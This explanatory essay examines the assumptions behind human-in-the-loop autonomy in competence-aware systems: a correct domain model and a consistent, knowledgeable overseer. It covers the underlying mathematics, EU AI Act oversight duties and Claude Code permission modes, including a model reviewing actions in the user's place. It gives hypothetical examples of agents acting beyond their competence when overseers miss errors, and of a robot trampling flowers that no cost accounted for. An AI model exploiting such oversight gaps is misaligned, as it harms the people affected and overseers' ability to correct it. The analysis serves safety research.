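# The assumptions behind human-in-the-loop autonomy: a correct domain model and an overseer who knows the agent and gives consistent feedback

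## Which systems rest on these assumptions, and what do the assumptions say?

*Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Zilberstein, 2015) defines a semi-autonomous system as one that can operate autonomously under some conditions but may require human intervention to reach its goals. It classifies many machines that people call autonomous as semi-autonomous. A robot vacuum cleaner that cannot climb stairs is one example. Another is the Mars rover Curiosity, which enters a safe mode when it detects certain irregularities and waits for engineers on Earth to send a new plan.

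Neither of these machines accounts for people in its planning. The rover stops, and people on Earth decide what happens next. Zilberstein calls such systems type I. In a type II system, the planner also represents what people may do and how uncertain that is, so it can predict that part of a task will need help and choose its route or timing accordingly. It needs a model of the person as well as a model of the world. Both models can be wrong, and the system's builders have to make assumptions about how wrong they are.

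The most explicit statement of these assumptions comes from research on competence-aware systems (CAS), a family of type II planners. A CAS chooses both an action and a level of autonomy, meaning how far a person takes part in that action. It learns from the person's responses which level suits which situation. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) introduced the model at a conference, and *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) revised and extended it for a journal. Where the two differ, the journal's definitions are the ones to use. Both papers use the term "human authority" for the person called the "overseer" here.

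### A car behind a parked truck

In the journal paper's running example, a self-driving car with a human driver on board comes up behind a parked truck that blocks its lane. To pass, the car has to use the oncoming lane, but from behind the truck it cannot detect whether anything is coming. It can Stop to let oncoming traffic through and give the truck time to move off, Edge out to get a better view without risking a crash, or Go and begin to pass.

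For their simulation, Basich and colleagues reduced this to three facts: how far the car is through the manoeuvre, where the oncoming vehicle is (possibly "unknown"), and whether that vehicle has given way. Go always moves the car forward, and the car crashes if it then shares a position with the other vehicle. Edge turns an unknown position into a known one; if the position is already known, Edge moves the car forward half the time. Every action carries a penalty of 1, and a crash carries a much larger one.

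A CAS for this car has three parts.

The **domain model** describes the world and what the agent's own actions do in it. Formally it is a tuple ⟨S, A, T, C, s₀, G⟩: states, actions, a transition function, costs, a starting state and a set of goal states. The transition function T carries most of the weight. For every state s and action a, it gives the probabilities of the states that may come next. A policy π picks an action for each state, and its expected total cost from s onwards is

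V(s) = C(s, π(s)) + Σ T(s, π(s), s′) · V(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. The planner looks for the policy with the lowest total. Whatever the car expects of Go therefore comes from T, and if T has the odds wrong, nothing in this arithmetic will reveal it.

The **autonomy model** ⟨L, κ, μ⟩ consists of the levels of autonomy L, the autonomy profile κ and the cost μ of operating at a given level, such as the wait for a remote operator to answer. For each state and action, κ lists the levels that the agent may use. Some of its restrictions are permanent, for example because the law forbids autonomous driving in a school zone or because snow interferes with the sensors. Others are tentative, and the agent can ask to have them lifted later.

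The **feedback model** ⟨Σ, λ, ρ, τ_H⟩ describes the overseer as the agent sees them. Σ is the set of signals the overseer can give. The feedback profile λ gives the probability of each signal, given the state, the action, its level and the level at which the agent last acted. The previous level is included because someone who was already watching may react differently from someone who was not. The cost ρ represents the overseer's time and effort. The human transition function τ_H replaces T when the overseer takes control, and gives the probability of each resulting state. In the cases Basich and colleagues consider, the agent starts without knowing λ or τ_H and estimates both from what the overseer does.

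The paper describes the actual overseer behind these estimates with two more quantities. The first, λ_H, is the true distribution of the overseer's signals. The second, κ_H, is the set of levels the overseer would actually allow for each state and action. Basich and colleagues describe κ_H as the overseer's belief about the agent's competence.

In this work, "competence" has the unusual meaning of the least costly level of autonomy for a state and action, given the overseer's true feedback λ_H. It therefore depends on both the person and the machine, whereas capability is what the machine can do successfully by itself. For example, a car may be capable of edging out, but if its driver grabs the wheel every time, its competence for that action may still be "let the human drive".

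### Four levels, four signals

The example uses four levels of autonomy, and each of them limits which signals the agent can receive.

| Level | What the overseer does | Possible signals |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomy (l₀) | Drives the car | None |
| Verified autonomy (l₁) | Approves or refuses a manoeuvre before it starts | Approval, disapproval |
| Supervised autonomy (l₂) | Watches, ready to take control | Override, or none |
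| Unsupervised autonomy (l₃) | Need not be involved, but may be able to take over | Override, or none |

Approval can be a spoken "yes" or a tap on a touchscreen. Any braking, accelerating or steering by the driver while the car has control counts as an override. In the conference version, Basich and colleagues allowed overrides only under supervision and took unsupervised autonomy to mean that no human was in the loop. In the journal version, they also allow a driver who happens to be present to override unsupervised autonomy, though they expect this to be rare.

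With levels and signals in place, the planner can calculate the probability of ending up in a state s′ after choosing an action and a level:

- No autonomy: τ_H(s, a, s′). The person is driving, so T drops out.
- Supervised or unsupervised: λ(none) · T(s, a, s′) + λ(override) · τ_H(s, a, s′).
- Verified: λ(approval) · (the supervised result) + λ(disapproval) · [s′ = s]. The square bracket equals 1 if the state stays as it was and 0 otherwise.

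The car still carries out an approved manoeuvre under supervision, and it stays where it is if the overseer refuses. If a system had only the verified level, an overseer who refused everything could leave the car stuck behind the truck for ever. This is a reason to keep a level at which the person performs the manoeuvre.

### One decision, from plan to update

Basich and colleagues leave verified autonomy out of the parked-truck simulation because decisions there come second by second, and asking for approval before each one could be impractical or even dangerous. In the conference version, the car needed approval before entering the oncoming lane, but once there it relied on the driver to override it.

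Suppose the car has stopped behind the truck with no view of the oncoming lane. At first, κ permits two levels, no autonomy and supervised autonomy. The planner chooses the action Edge at the supervised level. The car creeps out, and the driver keeps their hands off the wheel. The lack of an override counts as feedback, so the car records the state, the action, the level and "none" as one labelled example.

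The car can now see an approaching vehicle that has not given way. If the car tries Go under supervision, the simulated driver overrides it. The driver overrides Go when the car cannot see, or when there is oncoming traffic and the car has no priority. The driver overrides Edge when the car can already see, because it should then either go or wait. After the override, the driver has control, the next state depends on τ_H, and the car records another example, this time labeled "override".

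From these examples the agent re-estimates λ and τ_H, and the new estimates change the next plan. In the simulation, driving costs the overseer 10, supervising costs 1, and the car takes a penalty of 10 for each override. If all costs are weighted equally and only the current step is counted, a supervised attempt has an expected cost of 1 + 10p, where p is the estimated probability of an override, and handing over costs 10. (The action's own cost of 1 applies to both, so it is left out.) The car starts with no data on the driver, so it sets p at one half and favours the attempt, which has an expected cost of 6. Handing over becomes the lower-cost choice once p passes 0.9. The full calculation also adds the expected cost of everything that follows, so the real switching point will be different, but overrides still push the agent towards handing over, and supervision without overrides pushes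 it towards more autonomy.

In the last step, κ may change. If the driver hardly ever overrides Edge when the view is blocked, unsupervised autonomy will start to look even better, but κ does not yet permit it, so the agent must ask. Basich and colleagues call this gated exploration, in which the agent may try a new level only after the overseer agrees. No real person took part in these experiments, so a rule stood in for the overseer's consent and granted the new level when the likelihood of an override was below 0.05.

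During this cycle, the agent learns about the overseer but never revises T, its model of the road.

### The two assumptions

Basich and colleagues state the "two key assumptions" in section 5.2 of the journal paper, where they design an algorithm for cases in which overseers react to things that the agent leaves out of its planning. For example, a driver with a queue of cars behind them may take over from a car that is waiting safely. If the planner's states leave out the queue, these overrides look random. The algorithm searches the features that the car already tracks but does not use in planning, and adds those that best help to predict the feedback.

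The **domain-model assumption** is that the transition function supplied at the start is "sufficiently correct" for any scenario in which the agent is allowed to act autonomously under κ_H.

T must be right only within κ_H, the set of things the overseer would allow the agent to do alone. It may be badly wrong about passing a truck blind, provided that the overseer would never let the car do that alone. But κ_H is wider than what the agent may do today if the overseer is willing to grant more, so a generous overseer enlarges the set of situations that the designers must have modelled properly, perhaps without either party knowing it. The wording gives no number for "sufficiently", and it does not specify whether supervised action counts as acting autonomously. The equations suggest that it should, since they also use T under supervision whenever the overseer does not step in.

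The assumption covers only the transition function. But the paper concludes that the agent never needs to update its transition or reward functions directly, so in practice the paper assumes the costs are correct too.

The **overseer assumption** is that the human authority has "a sufficient understanding of the agent's capabilities" to stop the agent from executing an action it cannot perform successfully and to provide consistent feedback.

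A person can meet one of these demands without meeting the other. A driver who always lets the car pass blind is consistent but prevents nothing. Another driver stops every blind attempt to pass but approves or forbids edging out depending on mood. This driver prevents what has to be prevented but teaches the car very little about Edge.

Prevention also takes a different form at each level. Under verified autonomy the overseer refuses, and under supervision they take over in time. Under unsupervised autonomy there may be nobody watching, so the overseer has to prevent problems earlier, when deciding whether to grant the agent's request for that level. The paper's guarantee that an agent never uses a level its overseer would not allow is only as useful as that decision is sound.

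The two assumptions depend on each other. The overseer's knowledge determines where the agent may act autonomously, and the domain model has to be correct there. Basich and colleagues suggest that if one or both assumptions fail, their algorithm may still help identify the missing features, so that the transition and cost functions can be changed directly, for example through a software update.

### A different list in the same paper

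Section 7.2 of the journal paper, "Model Assumptions", gives another pair. Its "two main assumptions" are that the overseer provides consistent feedback and that this feedback comes from a stationary, Markovian distribution. Stationary means that the probabilities of the signals do not change over time. Markovian means that they depend on the present situation, which here includes the level last used, and not on earlier history. A driver who is still jumpy from a near miss an hour ago would violate this condition. The paper attributes the pair to its section 3.4, but the formal statement is among the definitions in section 4. This pair is also the older one, since Basich and colleagues gave only these two assumptions in the conference version.

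Consistency appears on both lists. Stationarity is closely tied to the overseer's understanding because, according to the journal paper, a feedback distribution that is stationary from the start "implies that the human has good knowledge of the system from the start". An overseer who is still finding out what the car can do will respond differently as they learn. Basich and colleagues concede that such early knowledge may be unrealistic in some domains, but they expect the feedback to settle eventually if the system's capabilities stay fixed.

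The converse does not hold, and this is the main difference between the lists. An overseer can be consistent and stationary but still mistaken. Suppose a car's sensors miss obstacles in dense fog, and its T makes no allowance for fog. Its driver doesn't know about the weakness, trusts the car, and never intervenes. Every condition in section 7.2 holds, but the car will learn from the driver's feedback that it needs no supervision in fog.

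Section 7.2 assumes that the overseer gives consistent signals and goes on giving them with the same probabilities. These assumptions concern whether the agent can learn the overseer's behaviour, which the paper's convergence theorems require. For that behaviour to be worth learning, section 5.2 adds that the overseer must stop infeasible actions and that the model T must be good enough wherever the overseer would allow autonomy.

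### The same structure in software agents

This structure also applies to software agents. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, describes a Manual mode in which the program asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. This is verified autonomy, and the user's approval or disapproval is the feedback. A mode called acceptEdits allows file edits without asking, and the user reviews them afterwards. Another, bypassPermissions, runs almost everything without asking, and Anthropic recommends it only inside isolated containers and virtual machines. Experienced users' habits resemble supervised autonomy. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, they approve fewer single steps, let the agent run, and interrupt more often when something looks unusual.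 *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers build such systems, found three common patterns of oversight: approval before an action, review after it, and a halt for human input when the software detects a risk. The review treats the level of autonomy as a setting that operators can adjust for each task and tool. Claude Code users can also do something like widening κ, by choosing "don't ask again" or writing rules that approve whole classes of command in advance.

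The parallel is limited because a user or a default setting usually picks the mode. The agent does not plan its own level from a learned model of the user, so most of these products are nearer to Zilberstein's type I. The overseer also need not be a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that a second model would review actions in the user's place for most individual and team subscribers, with a return to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. But anyone who approves a class of commands in advance relies on both assumptions, because the agent must be right about what those commands will do on that machine and the user must know what the agent might do with them. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written such a rule for shell commands. Many of these rules allow anything run through an interpreter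 such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically the same as allowing any command.

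## Why are the assumptions made?

When a driver takes the wheel from a self-driving car, the car may have misjudged the road, or the driver may have been nervous. The override alone doesn't show which. The domain-model assumption removes this ambiguity wherever the overseer would let the agent act alone. Because T is assumed to be correct there, the agent can attribute any surprising override to the overseer and never has to relearn T.

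If the domain model is correct, the agent only has to learn about the overseer, through λ and τ_H. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, an agent typically has to try actions to find out what they lead to. On a road, it might have to crash to learn which actions cause crashes.

The feedback also creates no extra work for the overseer, because every signal comes from help the person was already giving, as Basich and colleagues note in the conference version. Their simulated delivery robot had to cross roads and get through doors on a university campus. It needed about 275 signals to settle on the right level of autonomy in nearly all the situations it could still reach on one repeated delivery. When the deliveries varied, it needed about 375 to do the same across the whole campus.

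The assumption about the overseer covers what the designers did not foresee. Basich and colleagues think a complete model of the open world is infeasible, and ask only that the scenarios the designers did consider be "well-designed". A person may notice black ice that the sensors miss, and the agent can respect the person's refusal without knowing the reason for it. The journal paper presents this as an advantage, but it also acknowledges a trade-off between the designers' effort and the operator's. Stronger assumptions about the overseer leave the designers with less to build. For example, if the overseer always overrides actions that would break a legal, ethical or technical limit, the designers may not need to restrict κ at all.

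### What the agent is looking for

The agent's target is its competence, which the journal paper defines as

χ(s, a) = argmin over l in L of q*(s, (a, l); λ_H).

Here q* is the expected total cost of taking action a at level l in state s and following the best policy from then on, given the overseer's true feedback λ_H. The argmin picks the level with the lowest total.

The highest level that the overseer allows usually has the lowest expected cost, but not always. This example uses the costs from the parked-truck simulation, 1 for supervision and 10 for an override, and assumes that unsupervised autonomy itself has no cost to the driver. A driver watching the car edge out overrides it 30% of the time, but the same driver, looking up from a phone to find the car already moving, overrides it 50% of the time. Counting only the current step, the expected cost is 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 with supervision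 and 0.5 × 10 = 5 without it. The car's competence for this action is therefore supervised autonomy, even though the driver permits a higher level.

Basich and colleagues define competence by cost partly to avoid an arbitrary pass mark, such as a 95% success rate.

### The convergence argument

The journal paper argues in three steps that a CAS will end up using the right level everywhere.

Proposition 3 describes how the agent's estimate for one state and action, such as edging out with a blocked view, changes as signals arrive. It assumes that each signal is an independent draw from the same fixed distribution, λ_H(s, a). By the law of large numbers, the share of overrides in the agent's records then approaches the true probability of an override. If the driver overrides one attempt in ten, the typical error in the estimate is about 0.03 after 100 attempts and 0.003 after 10,000. The proof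 no longer applies if the driver's habits drift or if one override makes the next more likely.

Theorem 1 concerns the "expected value of sample information", which is how much the agent can expect to gain by seeing one more signal before it chooses a level. While the estimate is vague, a single override may change the choice from supervision to handing over. Once the estimate has settled on λ_H, no further signal can change the choice, so the value of another signal is zero. Basich and colleagues call a system in this condition λ-stationary. In both versions of the paper, one line of the algebra does not follow from the line before it, but the underlying idea still holds, because more information cannot improve a choice that already rests on exact knowledge. The new premise is that "no (s, a) is starved", which means the agent must keep receiving signals forever for every combination of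 state and action.

Theorem 2 moves from knowledge to action. A CAS is level-optimal if, in every state, it performs its chosen action at the level χ. An agent that knows λ_H can work out χ but may not have permission to use it, so the theorem adds premises about permission:

1. The agent starts with levels that the overseer would accept, and asks before trying a new one.
2. It can reach χ from its starting levels by moving between neighbouring levels, and the overseer would accept every level on the way.
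3. It stops exploring once the value of another signal falls below a small threshold everywhere, and from then on it uses the cheapest level it has permission for.

The second premise can fail in ordinary ways. Suppose a car starts with no autonomy, and its driver would be happy to supervise it but refuses to answer approval prompts. Verified autonomy, which requires those approvals, lies between no autonomy and supervised autonomy, so the car never reaches the supervised level.

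The third premise also has a weakness. The proof relies on what happens in the limit, but the agent reaches the threshold after a finite number of signals. One more signal can be worth almost nothing even when fifty more would change the decision, so an agent that stops at the threshold may have settled on the wrong level.

None of these premises requires T to be correct. Basich and colleagues point out that the system still converges to its competence even if the feedback looks random to the agent, though that competence may be low.

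### Endless feedback about rare situations

The starvation premise failed in the paper's simulations. When the campus robot repeated a single delivery, it became almost fully level-optimal by episode 150 in the states it could still reach, but stayed at about 90% over the whole state space because it no longer visited most of the states. With varied deliveries, it came close to 100% everywhere, but only by episode 450. The car in the conference version's obstacle-passing test also levelled off at about 90%. In the journal version, the car became level-optimal in every reachable state after slightly more than 100 signals, but never in the full state space, because it never entered part of it.

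An office robot can still do its job if there are a few situations it hasn't learned to handle. The premise is harder to accept when those situations are rare and dangerous. Suppose a driver would never override a certain manoeuvre. The car still needs 59 attempts without an override to rule out, with 95% confidence, an override probability of 0.05 or more (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05). If the situation comes up once a year, that takes 59 years.

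In practice, an agent gets round this by generalising. The feedback profiles in the journal paper's experiments were random forests, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees and can predict feedback in one state from feedback in similar ones. But the convergence proof counts signals separately for each state and action, and doesn't show that such predictions are right for a state the agent has hardly seen. In the conference version's obstacle-passing test, Basich and colleagues limited generalisation because the domain was safety-critical. If the driver approved of edging out while an oncoming vehicle was far away, the car could infer nothing about edging out with a vehicle at any other distance. This caution is sensible, but it means the car has to meet each case more times.

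Collecting the signals is risky. When the person drives from the start, the car gets no signal about whether they would have overridden it. To learn under supervision that its driver always stops it from passing blind, the car has to try repeatedly to pass blind, and each attempt is safe only if the driver stops it. Learning in dangerous situations therefore already depends on an overseer who stops the agent from attempting what it cannot do safely.

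### Optimal according to whom?

The cost q* depends on T, so "optimal" means optimal according to the agent's own model. In the earlier example, the car's T makes no allowance for fog and its driver never intervenes. Suppose a crash costs 500 and its probability in dense fog is 5%, but only 0.1% according to T. The expected crash cost of driving alone is then 25, but the car calculates it as 0.5. Handing over to a driver who copes well with fog costs 10. The car will therefore converge on unsupervised autonomy and be level-optimal by the paper's definition, although with a correct T it would have handed over.

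The overseer's beliefs matter just as much. Basich and colleagues write that a CAS "is only as competent as the human authority believes it to be". Underrating the agent wastes human effort, but overrating it is more dangerous, and Theorem 2 also holds in that case.

### The authors' two reasons

Basich and colleagues give little reason for assuming a correct domain model beyond saying that their method is for systems whose designers handled the foreseen scenarios well. They give two explicit reasons for assuming that the overseer knows the agent and gives consistent feedback.

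The first is that there are ways to improve the overseer's understanding so that they trust the system appropriately. The paper lists training before deployment, standardised feedback criteria and expert knowledge of the system. This shows that someone could meet the condition, but not that it holds. Whether training works and whether written criteria make people more consistent are empirical questions with their own literature. The CAS experiments could not answer them because all their feedback came from software.

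One of those experiments simulates an overseer who learns. The simulated person starts by giving the correct signal at least 60% of the time, and this rises by ten percentage points after each route, reaching 100% after four. The system converged about as fast as it did with people who were 90% or 100% consistent from the start. But the simulation treats ignorance as random noise, because the software picks a signal at random whenever the person departs from the rule, whereas the driver who overrates a car in fog makes the same mistake every time. The experiment therefore supports the hope that feedback will become consistent, but has little bearing on whether the overseer will stop the agent from attempting what it cannot do.

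Basich and colleagues also expect the effect of early mistakes to become negligible as feedback accumulates. In common situations it probably will. But if the agent has received only ten feedback signals in a situation, and five of them date from before the overseer knew the system, half of its evidence about that situation is still suspect.

Their second reason is that recognising potential failures and recovering from faults are separate areas of research, "orthogonal" to their own. This is fair for the mathematics, since the convergence proof does not use failure detection. It is much less convincing as a reason to expect safe operation. The assumption requires the overseer to recognise when the agent is about to attempt something it cannot do, but the paper leaves the question of how to do this to other researchers.

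Both reasons justify a research paper leaving part of the problem to other work. Before deploying such a system, though, someone still has to arrange for the assumptions to hold and check that they do.

### From presumption to legal duty

European law makes part of that list an obligation. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, such a system must reach its users in a form that enables its overseers to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system. They must also be able to detect anomalies, guard against relying on the system too much, interpret its output, override it, and halt it in a safe state.

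This is close to the overseer assumption, with its demands for understanding and the power to prevent, but Article 14 doesn't require an overseer to respond to the same situation the same way twice. Its closest rule applies to remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control.

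The Act also has a rough counterpart to the domain-model assumption. Human oversight particularly targets risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists risk management, accuracy and robustness among those requirements. As in a CAS, the engineers are supposed to get the system right first, and the overseer deals with what remains.

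Article 14 requires that the system enable overseers to understand it, "as appropriate and proportionate", but not that they do understand it. Providing a good manual might arguably be enough, even if nobody reads it. Article 26(2) narrows this gap by making the organisation that uses the system responsible for the overseers' competence, training, authority and support, as the independent guide *EU AI Act human oversight* explains. The training that Basich and colleagues mention as a possible remedy is therefore that organisation's responsibility. Meanwhile, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened companies' broader duty to ensure their staff's AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support its development.

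The high-risk duties, including Article 14, do not apply yet. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*). The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* puts the delays at 16 and 12 months. One reason given in the regulation is that the technical standards meant to show companies how to comply are late.

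Many of the machines that CAS research is meant for will come under these duties only indirectly. The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, which covers products regulated mainly by their own sector's laws. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* reports that the Commission must write the high-risk requirements into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. Motor vehicles were already in Section B, so an equivalent of Article 14 for the car behind the parked truck will have to come through vehicle law. According to the Omnibus, corresponding requirements are expected there "in due course".

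## When is a domain model correct enough?

To satisfy the domain-model assumption, an engineer has to know where the transition function T must be correct and how much error it can contain. Basich and colleagues base the requirement on κ_H, the levels of autonomy the overseer would allow, but don't specify how much error is acceptable.

### Where T has to be right

For a realistic overseer, this limit excludes very little, because the formal definition of κ_H includes every level that the overseer would allow "with nonzero probability", and anyone who makes occasional random mistakes will eventually allow almost anything. Suppose the overseer of a delivery robot means to keep it off staircases but approves one by mistake once in two hundred requests. Read literally, the definition then puts staircases inside κ_H, so T must be right about them too.

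Weighting each situation by how often the agent actually acts in it is more useful, because T matters most where the overseer intervenes least. Under supervised autonomy, the planner relies on T only to the extent that it expects no override. If a driver overrides nine attempts in ten, and the planner's estimates of the driver are right, an error in T shrinks to a tenth of its size in the planner's prediction.

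### How a small error grows

Suppose a robot's job consists of 50 independent steps, all of which must succeed. The model gives each step a 0.99 chance of success, but the true chance is 0.97. Under the model, the robot's chance of finishing the job is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. The true chance is 0.97⁵⁰, or about 0.22.

Engineers who test a single step could easily miss this error. In 100 trials, they should see one failure on average if the model's 0.99 chance of success is right, and three if the true chance is 0.97. But even with a correct model, about 8% of 100-trial tests would produce three or more failures.

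The general result behind this example is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. It limits how far a plan's value according to the model can be from its real value. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it as

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ · ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²).

- V is the real value of the plan and V̂ is its value according to the model. The lemma counts rewards between 0 and 1 per step instead of costs.
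- γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes rewards count for less the later they come. The fraction 1/(1 − γ) is the "effective horizon", roughly the number of steps that matter.
- ε_R is the largest error in the expected reward of any step.
- ε_T is the largest error in T. For each state, one adds up the differences between the true and the modelled probabilities of all possible next states, ignoring signs, and takes the worst total. In the 50-step example, the model is off by 0.02 for success and by 0.02 for failure, so ε_T is 0.04.

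The horizon is squared in the second term because a longer plan gives T more chances to be wrong, and each early mistake also affects the predictions for every later step. A reward error affects only the step where it occurs. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes reward errors as less severe than errors in the transition model.

With γ = 0.98, the effective horizon is 50 steps. If ε_T is 0.04 and the rewards are correct, the lemma allows an error of up to 49, although no plan can be worth more than 50. That is hardly a guarantee. Lobel and Parr traced the problem to the usual proof, which lets the model misplace a fresh portion of probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than all of it. They tracked the overlap instead, meaning the probability that the true and modelled predictions have in common. At least 1 − ε_T/2 of the overlap survives each step.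 Their bound,

|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)),

gives about 24.7 for the same numbers. They also constructed a two-state problem in which the error is exactly as large as the bound, so nobody can tighten it without assuming more about the problem. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further progress has to come from training better models, since a sharper analysis of the gap will not help.

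### A threshold

The overlap result also gives the number that Basich and colleagues leave out. After H steps, the model's probability for any event, such as the agent having crashed by then, can differ from the true probability by at most 1 − (1 − ε_T/2)^H. In the 50-step example, this limit is 0.64 and the actual gap is 0.39. To keep the gap below a tolerable size Δ, it is enough to keep the error per step, ε_T/2, below roughly Δ/H.

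The tolerable error depends on the stakes. In the earlier fog example, a crash cost 500 and handing over to the driver cost 10. An error of 0.02 in the probability of a crash shifts the expected cost by 10, the full cost of a handover, which could reverse the decision. For a plan of 50 steps, a total tolerance of 0.02 allows an error of 0.0004 per step. To show with 95% confidence that a supposedly safe step fails no more often than that, engineers would need about 7,500 trials of the step without a failure.

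This threshold is sufficient but not necessary, because errors can cancel out. For example, T may overstate the danger at one junction and understate it at the next. Relying on this would be unwise, though, because a planner looks for the plan with the lowest predicted cost and so tends to pick plans whose dangers T understates. Lobel and Parr show that the loss from following the plan the model ranks best can be up to twice the error for a single plan, since the model may overestimate the value of that plan and underestimate the value of the plan that is actually best.

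The discounted lemma does not cover CAS planners, which do not discount and continue until they reach a goal, however many steps that takes. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model* (Tarbouriech, Pirotta and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the lemma for this kind of problem. It applies only if the error in T is small relative to the length of the plan, measured as the plan's highest expected cost divided by the cost of the lowest-cost action. Without this condition, a plan that always reaches the goal in the model may never reach it in reality.

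A small error in the model's transition probabilities, T, can cause a large error in expected cost. Suppose a robot keeps pushing at a door until it opens. Each push costs 1 and the model gives it a 0.1 chance of working, for an expected cost of 10. If the real chance is 0.05, T is off by 0.05 and the expected cost is 20. If the real chance is zero, T is off by only 0.1, but the robot will push forever.

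Some versions of the lemma support limiting where T must be right. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) averages the error over the states and actions that the plan visits, instead of taking the worst error anywhere. In *Off-policy evaluation for MDPs with unknown structure* (2015), the guarantee has to hold only for the plan under evaluation. A robot that never uses the stairs doesn't need a good model of them. However, the planner has to compare routes before it chooses one. If the model underestimates the difficulty of the stairs, the planner may send the robot there, and then only the overseer's refusal will prevent the attempt.

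Whether a model is correct enough also depends on where its data came from. The survey of model-based reinforcement learning gives a second form of the lemma for models learned from recorded behaviour, in which the error has one part for the model's bias and another for how far the new plan departs from the behaviour that produced the data. A CAS is supposed to change its behaviour as it gains autonomy. If engineers fit T to records of early, cautious operation, they will have tested it least in the situations the agent reaches later.

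### Wrong numbers and missing features

So far, T has been a table with some wrong numbers, which more data will correct. But more data will not help if the table doesn't distinguish between situations that differ in reality.

Basich and colleagues give the example of a robot that can open push doors but not pull doors, and whose model does not record which is which. Suppose 70% of the doors in a building are push doors. After enough attempts, the robot will estimate its chance of opening a door at 0.7, and trying more doors will only confirm that estimate. The average is correct, but the true chance for any given door is either 1 or 0. After a failed attempt, the model still gives the next attempt at the same door a 0.7 chance, so it predicts a 91% chance of success within two tries, when the real chance is 70%.

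Other missing features affect the overseer's feedback but not the agent's abilities. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato et al., 2020) describes a campus robot that judges a crosswalk only by the number of vehicles nearby, while its overseer may also consider visibility, the time of day and the weather. If the robot crosses equally well in all these conditions, T is correct and only the feedback profile λ is too coarse. The domain-model assumption still holds in this case, and the CAS algorithm can repair the profile by adding features. The assumption fails if the model's probabilities are wrong by enough to matter, or if missing features change what the agent can do.

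The same feature can be harmless for one machine and critical for another. In the journal paper's simulations, a "cautious" overseer takes control when the car tries to overtake in snow, although the weather has no effect on the simulated car. Snow can interfere with a real car's sensors, so the same overrides in a real car could well be evidence that T is wrong.

An agent cannot tell from feedback alone whether its model predicts the outcomes of its actions correctly. In another example from the 2020 paper, a robot receives approval for half of the closed doors it meets and disapproval for the other half. Once its model includes door size, the robot can predict the overseer perfectly, because the overseer always approves light doors and never approves heavy ones. But if the robot is too weak to open heavy doors, T still contains a single success rate for both kinds, and the robot will avoid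 trying the heavy ones only as long as the overseer keeps refusing.

Even a perfect T can lead to harm if the cost function leaves something out. A delivery robot may correctly predict that the shortest route crosses a flower bed, and take that route because nobody assigned a cost to trampling flowers. Researchers call such harms negative side effects. Feedback can partly make up for the missing cost. If the overseer stops the robot at the flower bed every time, the penalty for overrides will make the planner prefer another route. This works only if the overseer is watching and cares about the flowers, so under unsupervised autonomy the robot may never receive the penalty.

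None of the published CAS simulations tests whether T is good enough. In the journal paper's navigation experiment, for example, overtaking succeeds with a probability of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 depending on the number of lanes, and turns at junctions always succeed. Basich and colleagues treated these parameters as known and gave them to the planner in advance. Even their experiments on missing features left out only features that affected the simulated overseers, not the car. The results show how quickly a CAS learns about a person when its model of the world is already right. But the group's preliminary tests on a prototype car suggested that specifying a perfect model for a messy real environment "is a non-trivial task", even for experts.

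### Finding the blind spots

Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that learn in a simulator that lacks some features of the real world. They describe a car whose simulator contained no emergency vehicles. On a real road, the car cannot distinguish a street with an ambulance from one without, so it drives on when it should pull over. They call a simulator state a blind spot if the agent's chosen action would be unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that look like that state to the agent.

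The method relies on an "oracle", usually a person, who either demonstrates the task or watches the agent and corrects it. If the oracle is right, a single correction proves that a state is a blind spot, but no number of acceptable outcomes proves that it isn't one. If one street in a thousand has an ambulance, a car has a 37% chance of driving down a thousand streets without meeting one. Demonstrations are harder to interpret than corrections, because a person who departs from the agent's plan may have chosen another acceptable action.

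The method first estimates how unreliable the labels are and combines all the labels for each state into one judgement. It then trains a classifier to predict blind spots in states that have no labels. Because blind spots are rare, the method repeats the known examples in the training data, then corrects the inflated probabilities that result. When the predicted probability passes a threshold, the agent asks for help. It does not relearn its behaviour, because if two situations look identical to it, any change made for one also applies to the other.

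Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested this on two simulated games. The classifier predicted blind spots better than the baseline methods, and the agent could use it to ask for help selectively. Corrections were informative, but demonstrations were less dependable because in some cases they never covered important mistakes the agent would have made.

The approach works only if blind spots correlate with something the agent can observe. A car that cannot recognise ambulances may still learn to be careful around vehicles of a certain size or colour. The approach also requires an oracle who knows which actions are acceptable, so it compensates for a faulty T by relying more on the overseer.

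One can look for an agent's blind spots in its behaviour. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (2021) used demonstrations by a simulated agent that could not tell red from green. The method inferred both the colour-blindness and which colour the agent was probably assuming. But when the agent's actions were 30% noise, a version of the method that made no allowance for noise wrongly inferred further blind spots from the random actions.

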